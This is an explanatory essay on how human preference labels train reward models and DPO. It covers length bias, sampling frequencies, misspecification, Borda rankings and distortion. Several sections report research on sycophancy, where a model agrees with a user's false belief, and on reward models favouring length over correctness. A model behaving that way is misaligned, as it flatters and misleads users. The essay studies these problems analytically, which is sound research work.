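Two developers could run flawless experiments on the same annotators and reach opposite conclusions about bullet points, each correct for its own mix of long and short answers. If a quarter of a third developer's answers were long, the average effect would be zero, and that developer might report that annotators don't care about bullet points.

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) shows that such differences depend on how much the feature's effect varies with the other features and how far the two distributions differ. Here, the effect of bullet points is 0.4 higher for long answers than for short ones, and the share of long answers differs by 0.4. The product, 0.16, is the difference between +0.10 and −0.06. If bullet points had the same effect on every answer, the share of long answers would not matter.

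Most researchers give every combination of features equal weight, as in 88% of the conjoint studies in political science journals that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed. In one of these, a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, 1,583 people compared imaginary candidates. Because the features were drawn uniformly, two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of the 296 real Republican legislators.

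With these profiles, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's chance of winning by −0.09 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the same choices and used it to simulate the experiment with profiles that resembled real members of Congress. The effect of being a woman was −1.98 points with Republican profiles and +5.69 points with Democratic ones. These figures depend on the fitted model, since nobody ran the new experiment on real voters. For presidential candidates, the effect of gender varied little with other attributes, and changing the profiles made little difference.

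For language models, the relevant mix of long and short answers is usually the one the deployed model will produce, and training changes that mix. If training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 50%, the average effect of bullet points goes from −0.06 to +0.10. Recording separate effects for long and short answers is more useful, because a developer can then calculate the average for any mix.

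An experiment can also change how much people notice a feature. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that respondents concentrate on the few attributes they are shown, which exaggerates the effects of those attributes. In their model, respondents can give a prominent attribute so much weight that its effect changes direction. They cite research in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did nothing when given the same information about their own mayor. Fu and Li predicted that adding other attributes would shrink or reverse an attribute's effect, and found support in existing data and new experiments.

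Annotators have one advantage over these voters because they judge the actual text a user would read, not a description of it. But an annotator who compares two answers that are identical except for bullet points can hardly avoid judging the bullet points, whereas a user who reads only one answer may not notice them.

### Length as a cue and as a cause

Researchers have argued most about length, partly because "people prefer longer responses" can mean several things. Length itself may have no effect on annotators, and longer responses may just tend to contain content they want. Annotators who can't check the facts may treat length as a sign of quality. Or people may want a longer answer for its own sake, as someone who asks for a bedtime story does.

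An experiment that changes only the length can test whether length affects choices, but it can't separate annotators who are misled by length from those who enjoy it, because both groups would choose the longer response. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the labels, such as Wu and Aji's results. Their crowd workers favoured long answers with major errors over short correct ones, while their experts did the opposite, which suggests that length misled at least some of the crowd workers.

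Early work on reward models treated length mainly as a nuisance. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found a strong correlation between reward and length. They used a causal diagram like that in Tien and colleagues' robot study, with length as the confounder. To correct for length, they train two reward models together. The large one is meant to learn what people want, while the small one is given a deliberately garbled version of the text, from which it can learn little except length. After training, the developer uses only the large model.

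Shen and colleagues argue that the correlation contradicts human intent, because length alone should not determine how helpful or harmless a response is. The premise is true, but a strong correlation doesn't show that length alone determines the reward. Complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones, so even a perfect reward model would tend to score long responses higher.

Removing the correlation entirely can therefore introduce a new error. Suppose people care only about completeness, so that r = c, and completeness has a correlation of 0.5 with length, l, when both have a variance of 1. The reward that remains after we remove everything length can predict is

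r' = c − 0.5·l

If two answers are equally complete and one is a standard deviation longer, people are indifferent between them. But the correction makes r' 0.5 lower for the longer answer, so r' wrongly predicts that people will prefer it only 38% of the time.

A later paper, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), proposes another correction but is more cautious. It leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, noting that people often favour detailed responses and sometimes ask for them.

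*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the best evidence that length has some value of its own. The paper fits a choice model to 115,396 public votes from LM Arena, with separate terms for length, twelve other style features and an AI judge's accuracy score. Accuracy mattered most. With the other features held equal, a response one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long, given the spread of lengths in the data) won 60% of the time.

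Tastes also differed among users. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter responses and 42% prefer a response without a table. They infer these percentages from a model that assumes each taste follows a bell curve across the population, so a different curve might give different percentages.

The 60% may overstate how much people like length itself. The arena assigned models at random but not lengths, and the analysis doesn't control for completeness, so the estimated effect of length probably includes some of the effect of completeness. The accuracy scores are also imperfect. A second AI judge placed 81% of responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high), and where the scores miss a real difference in accuracy, the length estimate may include the effect of that difference too. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend a reward model that ignores length altogether.

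In some settings, length is a poor guide to quality, whether or not people prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which examines answers to clinical cases, reports that winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones and that preference scores were negatively associated with qualities critical to safety. These results don't show that the extra length caused the wins, but they do mean that a developer of a medical assistant can't rely on preference labels to reward safe answers, even if the labels record patients' tastes perfectly.

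A developer also needs to know whether a reward model favours length more than people do, even if people do prefer longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests this with pairs in which a language model has rewritten a response to strengthen one feature. It measures how often the reward model favours the rewritten version and how often the reward model disagrees with the majority of human judges. Suppose a reward model picks the longer version in all of 100 pairs, and most people agree in 60 of them. Its choices match the general preference for longer responses but contradict the majority in the other 40 pairs, and a policy trained on its scores would lengthen those answers too.

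## Why pair frequencies matter when the reward model cannot fit the data

Sampling schemes show some pairs of responses far more often than others. With unlimited labels, this doesn't affect the rewards a model learns, provided the model can match people's choice probabilities on every pair. A misspecified model, which can't match them all, has to compromise between pairs, and pairs shown more often count more.

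### When sampling affects only precision

In the Great Fire example, the rewards that fit both comparisons involving the short correct answer imply that the long correct answer beats the long wrong one 61% of the time. The true figure is 90%. If it were 61%, a developer with enough labels would learn these rewards whether the three pairs were equally common or one of them made up 98% of the data.

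In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent the true rewards, minimising the expected loss gives the true choice probability for every pair that appears in the data. The reward difference between two responses is determined only if a chain of compared pairs also connects them. If annotators compared long answers only with long ones and short answers only with short ones, we could add the same amount, however large, to the reward of every long answer without changing the loss.

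Pair frequencies still affect precision. Comparing the two long answers directly a hundred times would estimate their reward gap with a standard error of about 0.20. Comparing each of them with the short answer a hundred times would use twice as many labels and give a larger standard error of 0.30.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured how well real datasets connect the responses a developer cares about. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF scored less than a quarter as high on connectivity as SHP, and its reward model was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). The datasets also differ in how their labels were produced, so connectivity may explain only part of the gap in accuracy.

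When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the choice of rivals also matters less. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the same policy then has the highest possible win rate against every distribution of rivals.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the rewards describe people, however. Large-against-small pairs like Olmo 3's involve no human judgement, yet Pukdee and colleagues show that such data always fit the Bradley-Terry model if the two models write their responses independently. The reward is then

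r(x, y) = log( π_large(y | x) / π_small(y | x) )

A text that the large model is twice as likely to write gets a reward of 0.69, whatever people think of it. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO learns when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. This independence assumption guarantees that the Bradley-Terry model fits, although they say that their result doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

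### How the loss weights each pair

Let p be the true share of annotators who choose y over y', and let q be the share the reward model predicts. On average, a record of this pair adds −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) to the loss. We can split this into a part that depends only on the annotators and a part that measures the model's error:

D(p, q) = p log( p / q ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − q) )

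This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. For a given prompt, the expected loss is therefore

constant + Σ μ(y, y' | x) · D(p, q)

where the sum runs over pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for any preferences, whether or not they follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the model can make every divergence zero, the weights μ don't matter. If it can't, a pair that appears twice as often counts twice as much, so the model tends to fit the common pairs best.

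For example, no three rewards can match all the original Great Fire percentages (70%, 60% and 90%). The table gives the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model's predictions when the three pairs are equally common, and when one pair makes up 80% of the data and the other two 10% each.

| Pairs in the data | Long correct beats short correct | Long wrong beats short correct | Long correct beats long wrong |
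|---|---|---|---|
| True percentages | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| All equally common | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% long correct against short correct | 72% | 45% | 75% |
| 80% long wrong against short correct | 83% | 58% | 77% |
| 80% long correct against long wrong | 86% | 44% | 88% |

In the last three rows, the model is within two points of the truth on the common pair and further off on the others. Even with the same annotators, the sampling scheme also determines whether the long wrong answer gets a higher reward than the short correct one.

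When a Bradley-Terry model can give every response its own reward, the best fit reproduces each response's total number of wins. With equal pair frequencies, the short correct answer and the long wrong answer each win 35% of their comparisons, so they get the same reward.

When a reward model cannot fit the data, the pair frequencies can lead it to give the wrong response the highest reward, even when that response loses to the right one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. If the pairs are equally common, B gets the highest reward because its large margin over C outweighs its small deficit against A. If annotators compare A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as they compare each of the other two pairs, A gets the highest reward.

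In Xing's example, A is much better than C, but the difference is hard to notice. The 60% therefore reflects annotators' limited attention rather than a small difference in quality. With only the labels, a reward model can't distinguish between these two explanations.

More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on simulated choices. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they did not.

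Zhang and Ranganath point out a related problem with DPO. Its loss weights pairs by how often they appear in the dataset, but a policy's win rate depends on the responses the policy generates. Training could improve the loss by ranking two recorded responses better, yet lower the win rate by making the policy more likely to generate bad responses that are absent from the data. They suggest using the win rate to decide which version of a model to keep.

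### A policy that DPO makes worse

DPO derives rewards from the language model's own probabilities, so limits on the policies the model can represent also limit the rewards it can represent. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows the consequences in an example with one prompt and three responses.

Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. B therefore beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 73% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to

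e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1

It starts at θ = 0, where the three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 1.

A strength of 1 for the penalty on moving away from the starting policy reproduces the paper's figures. With that strength, DPO's rewards are θ for A, −θ for B and 0 for C, apart from a shared constant. A positive θ ranks the responses A, C, B, and a negative θ ranks them B, C, A. No value of θ gives the correct order, B, A, C. Comparisons of A with C raise θ, while comparisons of the other two pairs lower it.

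| Relative frequency of A–B, B–C and A–C | θ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

With 50 comparisons of A with C and only 5 of each other pair, DPO makes the best response, B, the least likely and lowers the expected reward below its starting value. Annotators usually preferred B when they saw it, but this policy can fit A's more numerous wins over C only by making B less likely. DPO makes the policy worse whenever A–C comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each other pair.

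More labels or better overlap would not help, because the figures already assume unlimited labels, every pair appears, and the starting policy gives each response a one-in-three chance. A separate reward model with three free rewards would recover 1, 2 and 0 from either set of counts. Reinforcement learning could then use these rewards to train the same one-parameter policy, which would make B more likely.

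### Gopalan and colleagues' remedy

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's reward and learns the corrections together with the policy. Unrestricted corrections could account for all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would not change which policy RLHF chooses, according to an approximation that holds near the starting policy.

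In the three-response example, the allowed corrections add the same amount to A and B, and any amount to C. The corrections can account for the comparisons with C, so θ only has to match the reward gap between A and B, which is −1. The policy's own rewards for A and B differ by θ − (−θ) = 2θ, so θ = −0.5. The policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, for an expected reward of 1.20. These results are the same for both sets of counts.

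The policy could do better than this. The approximation is accurate only when the penalty is strong. At a penalty strength of 1, maximising the true expected reward minus the penalty gives θ close to −1 and an expected reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO removes the dependence on pair frequencies here but achieves less than half of the possible improvement.

In a language model, AuxDPO learns a correction for each of the two responses in every record. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on some MMLU-Pro questions and tested on others, the model answered 46.6% correctly after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

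These are large gains, but they don't show that pair frequencies caused DPO's weaker results, because the language-model experiments never varied those frequencies while holding everything else fixed. A separate correction for each response could also absorb mistaken labels, which would help even if the policy were flexible enough. The best evidence for the paper's explanation is that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, which is when the policy is least flexible.

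### A learned preference with the opposite sign

Misspecification can also reverse a conclusion about a feature of the responses. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They ask when a preference for agreement in the comparisons leads to higher rewards for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues measure the preference for agreement in the comparisons as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, weighting each pair by how often the starting policy would produce it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. They constructed an example in which the model does not fit and the average and the difference in mean rewards have opposite signs.

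Responses P and Q agree with the user's false belief, while R and S correct it. The starting policy generates P, Q, R and S with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and annotators compare pairs of responses drawn independently from it. The table leaves out pairs of identical responses.

| Pair | Share of comparisons | True chance that the first wins | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q against R | 47% | 36% | 47% |
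| P against Q | 16% | 49% | 43% |
| Q against S | 16% | 98% | 58% |
| P against R | 9% | 41% | 40% |
| R against S | 9% | 6% | 60% |
| P against S | 3% | 13% | 50% |

The average log-odds favour agreement (+0.316), but the learned reward gap favours correction (−0.066). If all six pairs appeared equally often, the learned gap, averaged over responses in the same way, would be about +0.30. A developer could therefore conclude that annotators reward agreement or that they reward correction, depending on how the pairs were sampled.

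The reversal depends partly on the use of log-odds, which give great weight to Q's 98% win rate over S. By plain win rate, agreeing responses win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, which matches the sign of the learned gap. So it isn't obvious that the learned reward is the misleading figure here. The example does clearly show that the sign of the learned gap can change with the pair frequencies.

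Shapira and colleagues also prove a condition that rules out such a reversal. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities for agreeing-against-correcting pairs, and suppose all the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average log-odds exceed

ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

then the learned gap is also positive. With probabilities between 20% and 80% and an average error of 2 percentage points, average log-odds above 0.125 are enough. In the constructed example the average error is 17 points, so the condition gives no protection.

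### Larger models and cyclic preferences

A policy with a second parameter would solve the problem in Gopalan and colleagues' example. It could set the three probabilities freely, so DPO would recover the right rewards from either set of counts. Real language models have billions of parameters, so misspecification might matter little for them.

A larger reward model probably helps less than this suggests. It could fit all the recorded labels, but its predictions for new pairs would still depend on features that texts share. For such a model, how often each kind of pair appears matters more than how often each individual pair does. One such kind is a long, accurate answer paired with a short, vague one.

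No amount of flexibility can fix the misfit in the Great Fire and sycophancy examples. A reward model gives each response one number, however large the network, and the differences between these numbers cancel around any loop:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

According to Xing, when a chain of comparisons connects all the responses, rewards that fit the Bradley-Terry model exist if and only if the true log-odds sum to zero around every loop. In the Great Fire example, going from the long correct answer to the long wrong one, then to the short one and back, gives 2.20 + 0.41 − 0.85 = 1.76, so no such rewards exist.

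The Great Fire preferences still have a clear favourite, since the long correct answer beats both others. In the sycophancy example, the majority preferences form a cycle: Q beats S, S beats R, and R beats Q. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities, and the pair frequencies influence which one. Such a cycle can arise even if each person has a consistent ranking, because people's rankings can differ.

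Xing looked for departures from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single score, in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), excluding ties. The scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). After a correction for noise, using scores lost only an estimated 0.0013 bits per comparison, where the result of a fair coin flip carries 1 bit.

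This suggests that one score per model is nearly adequate for a leaderboard. It is weaker evidence about individual responses, because the votes combine many prompts and users, and averaging may hide cycles as well as create them. The estimated departure was largest for coding prompts, which is consistent with Xing's idea about attention but doesn't establish it.

A developer can avoid the restriction by training a judge that reads both responses together and predicts which one people will choose. Zhang and Ranganath compared such judges with reward models on two datasets, using labels from another model. The judge was more accurate on HH-RLHF (85.2% against 81.4%). The reward model was more accurate on OpenAssistant (82.8% against 80.5%), where the original data rank all the responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry assumption seems to help when the labels come from a ranking and to hurt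 in at least some other cases.

Even a perfect judge doesn't determine what a policy should write when preferences are cyclic. In the sycophancy example, R is the best reply if the rival is usually Q, S if the rival is usually R, and Q if the rival is usually S. The developer can look for a mixture of responses that no rival policy beats more than half the time, but otherwise has to decide which rivals matter.

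## Rankings that change with the sampler when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, their pooled choices usually don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if each annotator follows it exactly. A reward model fitted to those choices is then misspecified, and its rewards depend on which pairs the annotators saw.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three responses and two equally common types of annotator.

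| Response | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Type A's rewards for y1 and y2 differ by 5, so type A annotators choose y1 over y2 99.3% of the time. Type B annotators choose y1 0.2% of the time. In the pooled data, y1 beats y2 49.8% of the time, y1 beats y3 57.5%, and y2 beats y3 52.0%.

No single set of rewards fits these three numbers. The two comparisons with y3 have log-odds of 0.302 and 0.082. A Bradley-Terry model that matched them would put y1 ahead of y2 by 0.22 and predict that y1 beats y2 55% of the time, but y1 loses to y2 slightly more often than it wins.

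The misfit arises because pooling averages probabilities, while the Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds to add up, as they do within each type. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so a gap of 5 one way and a gap of 6 the other both give near-certain choices, which almost cancel in the average. The smaller gaps between these responses and y3 lie on the steeper part of the curve.

### The fitted reward follows the Borda score

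The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score assumed uniformly sampled pairs. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any distribution D, provided that both responses in a pair are independent draws from D. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a separate reward for each response. For one prompt, the expected loss is

− Σ D(y) · D(y') · P(y preferred to y') · log σ( r(y) − r(y') )

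where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to r(y) is

D(y) · Σ D(z) · [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y preferred to z) ]

where the sum runs over rivals z. At the minimum this is zero, so

Σ D(z) · P(y preferred to z) = Σ D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is the Borda score of y against D. The right side is the function f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)), evaluated at t = r(y). This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

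Independent draws matter because they give every response the same distribution of rivals. If the distributions differ, so does f, and the ranking need not follow the win rates in the data. In the Great Fire example, if 80% of comparisons pair the long correct answer with the short correct one and the other two pairs make up 10% each, the long wrong answer wins 35% of its comparisons and the short correct answer wins 31%. The fitted model still gives the short correct answer a higher reward than the long wrong one, because the short correct answer was usually compared with the strongest rival, the long correct answer.

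The higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. A response with a high score can still be rare if the starting model rarely wrote it. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) give another reason not to equate DPO with Borda voting. They prove that DPO violates two requirements about how a response's probability should change when new voters join, both of which the standard probabilistic version of Borda voting meets.

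### A small change in the sampler

The table gives the Borda scores for Shirali and colleagues' example under three samplers. One draws y1, y2 and y3 equally often. The other two draw y1 and y2 equally often and y3 less often.

| Share of y3 among sampled responses | Borda score of y1 | Borda score of y2 | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | y2 |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | y1 |
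| 33% | 52.4% | 50.7% | y1 |

y2 has a tiny advantage over y1 when the two are compared directly, but y1 does better than y2 against y3, by 5.5 percentage points. Once y3 makes up more than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, this second difference outweighs the first and y1 ranks above y2. The annotators' preferences have not changed, and the average rewards are still 4.5, 5 and 4.

The example proves that the order can depend on the sampler even with unlimited labels and full coverage, but it gives little indication of how much this matters. The first two rows are near-ties, and a developer would need more than ten million labels to detect the difference in the second row. The uniform sampler gives a clearer reversal, with y1 ahead by 1.7 points even though y2 has the higher average reward.

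The order also depends on how decisively people choose. If we halve every reward gap, both types make more mistakes, and y2 overtakes y1 under the uniform sampler, 52.3% to 51.3%. The order of the average rewards does not change.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in real opinions, using Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers divided respondents into Republican, Democratic and unaffiliated groups, and inferred each group's reward for each option from how many of the group's members picked that option.

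When rivals were drawn uniformly, option C had the highest Borda score, although it was each group's second or third choice. Option D had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to different rivals removed C from first place.

Changing the sampler could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys (20%), and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampler's probability was enough to change the ranking. The other 80% of questions had the same ranking under every sampler.

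The surveys show that ordinary political disagreement, and not only specially chosen numbers, can make a ranking depend on the sampler. But the percentages don't measure how often this happens with language models. The respondents described their own plans and never compared two options, so both the rewards and the pairwise choices come from a model. The analysis also treats everyone in a political group as having the same rewards.

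### Paraphrases as extra rivals

A language model often writes the same answer in several wordings. Each wording counts as a separate response to compare against, so the number of paraphrases affects the Borda scores of all the other responses.

If the three Great Fire answers are equally common, the short correct answer and the long wrong answer both have a Borda score of 40%. If we add a paraphrase of the short correct answer, such as "It was 1666.", that people judge exactly as they judge the original, and all four candidates are equally common, the long wrong answer scores 45% and the short correct answer 42.5%. If we instead add a paraphrase of the long correct answer, the long wrong answer scores 32.5% and the short correct answer 37.5%. Whether the wrong answer earns a higher reward than the short correct one therefore depends on which correct answer is paraphrased.

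*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a weighted version of the usual loss to prevent this. The method represents each response as a point in space, typically using an embedding (a list of numbers computed from the text), so that similar texts lie close together. Each response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. Two near-identical paraphrases split a region between them, so together they count about as much as one response.

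Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators' rewards change smoothly with distance in the space. If a sufficiently close copy of a response is added, the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original, and the other rewards barely change. The usual loss has no such guarantee. They also compared the methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding clones changed the rewards from the usual loss significantly more than those from the weighted method. Because the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, it illustrates the theorem more than it tests how well the method works in practice.

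The method depends on a distance measure that reflects what people care about. The long correct and long wrong answers differ by one digit, so an ordinary embedding would probably place them very close together. If the method treats them as clones, each gets a quarter of the weight and the short correct answer gets half. The long wrong answer then scores 45% and the short correct answer 42.5%, the same result that the redundant paraphrase produced.

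Even with a good measure of distance, the weights only replace the sampler's distribution of rival outputs with one spread evenly over the chosen space, so the rankings still depend on a distribution of rivals. The even distribution is an improvement if the number of paraphrases was arbitrary, but a developer still has to justify the choice of space.

### How much average utility training can lose

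A changed ranking may do little harm if people like the two responses about equally. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, studies how bad the result can be for the average person. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy a training method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy could give people only half the average utility that was available.

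The paper gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assumes they choose y over y' with probability σ( β · (u(y) − u(y')) ). A larger β makes choices more decisive. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

B = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

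when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 for large β. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority values one response highly, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, so the labels contain no clue to which response the minority values.

RLHF does worse. If nothing limits how far training can move the policy and the pairs are drawn independently, RLHF's distortion is at most B², which is 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum.

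The larger losses come from combining an unsuitable sampler with the usual limit on how far the policy can move. Suppose β = 5, and 3% of people value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. The other 97% value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. If c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, the rewards for a and b depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because 3% of people strongly prefer it, so b gets a higher reward than a.

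That would do no harm if training could move the policy to c, which is better than both. But suppose the starting policy produces a and b equally often and c almost never, and the limit keeps c rare. RLHF then moves the policy towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead of a, which has 0.19. The loss in this kind of example grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, the loss is a factor of about 500 in a more extreme version. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion is unbounded for any β.

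These are worst cases, and the example needs a sampler that almost exclusively shows a response the starting policy almost never produces. Developers who draw pairs from the policy they are about to train avoid that mismatch. The paper leaves open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions agree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine the mismatch in more detail for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, and are more favourable to the method, which their subtitle calls "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

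*Distortion of AI Alignment* also applies its results to public leaderboards, since these fit the same model to votes. It warns that Chatbot Arena matches new and highly ranked models more often, which makes the pairs correlated, and distortion has no upper limit in that case. The practical effect is probably much smaller, because using one score per model only slightly worsened the fit in Xing's analysis of the arena's votes. However, a good fit to the votes doesn't guarantee high average utility.

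Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the minimum distortion B under every sampler that gives each pair some chance of appearing. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. It uses the preference probability for each pair directly, so how often a pair appears affects only the precision of the estimate. However, Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning violates monotonicity when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is weak enough. Monotonicity is the basic requirement that extra support for a response should not make it less likely, and DPO always satisfies it.

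### What anonymous labels can't reveal

It might seem that a better loss function could recover the average reward from ordinary preference data. It can't if the labels are anonymous and the analyst can't link those from the same person. Two populations with opposite average preferences can produce identical data:

- In the first, everyone's reward for y is 0.41 higher than for y'.
- In the second, two thirds of people have a reward for y that is 2.2 higher, and the other third have a reward for y' that is 6 higher.

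In both populations, y wins 60% of comparisons. The average gap is 0.41 in favour of y in the first and 0.53 in favour of y' in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues, and Shirali and colleagues each prove a version of this impossibility. In Procaccia and colleagues' version, the error in the estimated average rewards can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators and two responses.

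A second label from each person would help distinguish the two populations. If people judged the same pair twice, with independent errors, they would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first population and 88% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels like these to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then add a correction to DPO. The correction is approximate, and the assumption of independent errors is doubtful when people remember their first answer.

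With still more information, a developer can recover the average exactly. Suppose one annotator of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Among these, the odds in favour of y are the product of each type's odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their reward gaps. A unanimity filter distorts the pair effect, but it is correct here because the estimand is the average instead.

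Using only the pairs on which the types agree also wastes a lot of data. In the first example, types A and B agree about y1 and y2 less than 1% of the time. When they agree, they choose y2 73% of the time, which correctly implies that y2's total reward is 1 higher than y1's. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the right answer must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the labels, but the developer would have to know the types.

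They tested the unanimity method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the improvement required many more judgements.

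### Average reward or win rate

Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the right target for a single model that serves everyone, partly because it doesn't depend on who collected the data or how. They also consider other rules for choosing an output. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, so it shouldn't change which output a sensible rule selects. But it can change the result of a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person. In the first example, this rule selects y3, which gives both types a reward of 4, but it selects y2 if we add 10 to all of type A's rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

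Average reward also depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone gives response B a reward of 0.5, while 90% of people slightly prefer response A and give it 1, and the other 10% find A offensive and give it −10. Response A wins 56% of comparisons, but its average reward is −0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training on their choices removes information that matters a great deal to the minority and that the majority only slightly prefer not to see.

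The main difficulty with averaging rewards is that a person's reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model measures only how consistently they choose, not how strongly they feel. Type B's gap of 6 between y2 and y1 means they choose y2 99.8% of the time. If they chose it 99.2% of the time, the gap would be 4.8 and y1 would have the higher average reward. The ranking therefore depends on a difference in consistency that almost no dataset could measure, and a careful annotator has more influence on the average than a hasty one who cares just as much. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a person's reward function may not exist in some settings, in which case the target has to use choice probabilities.

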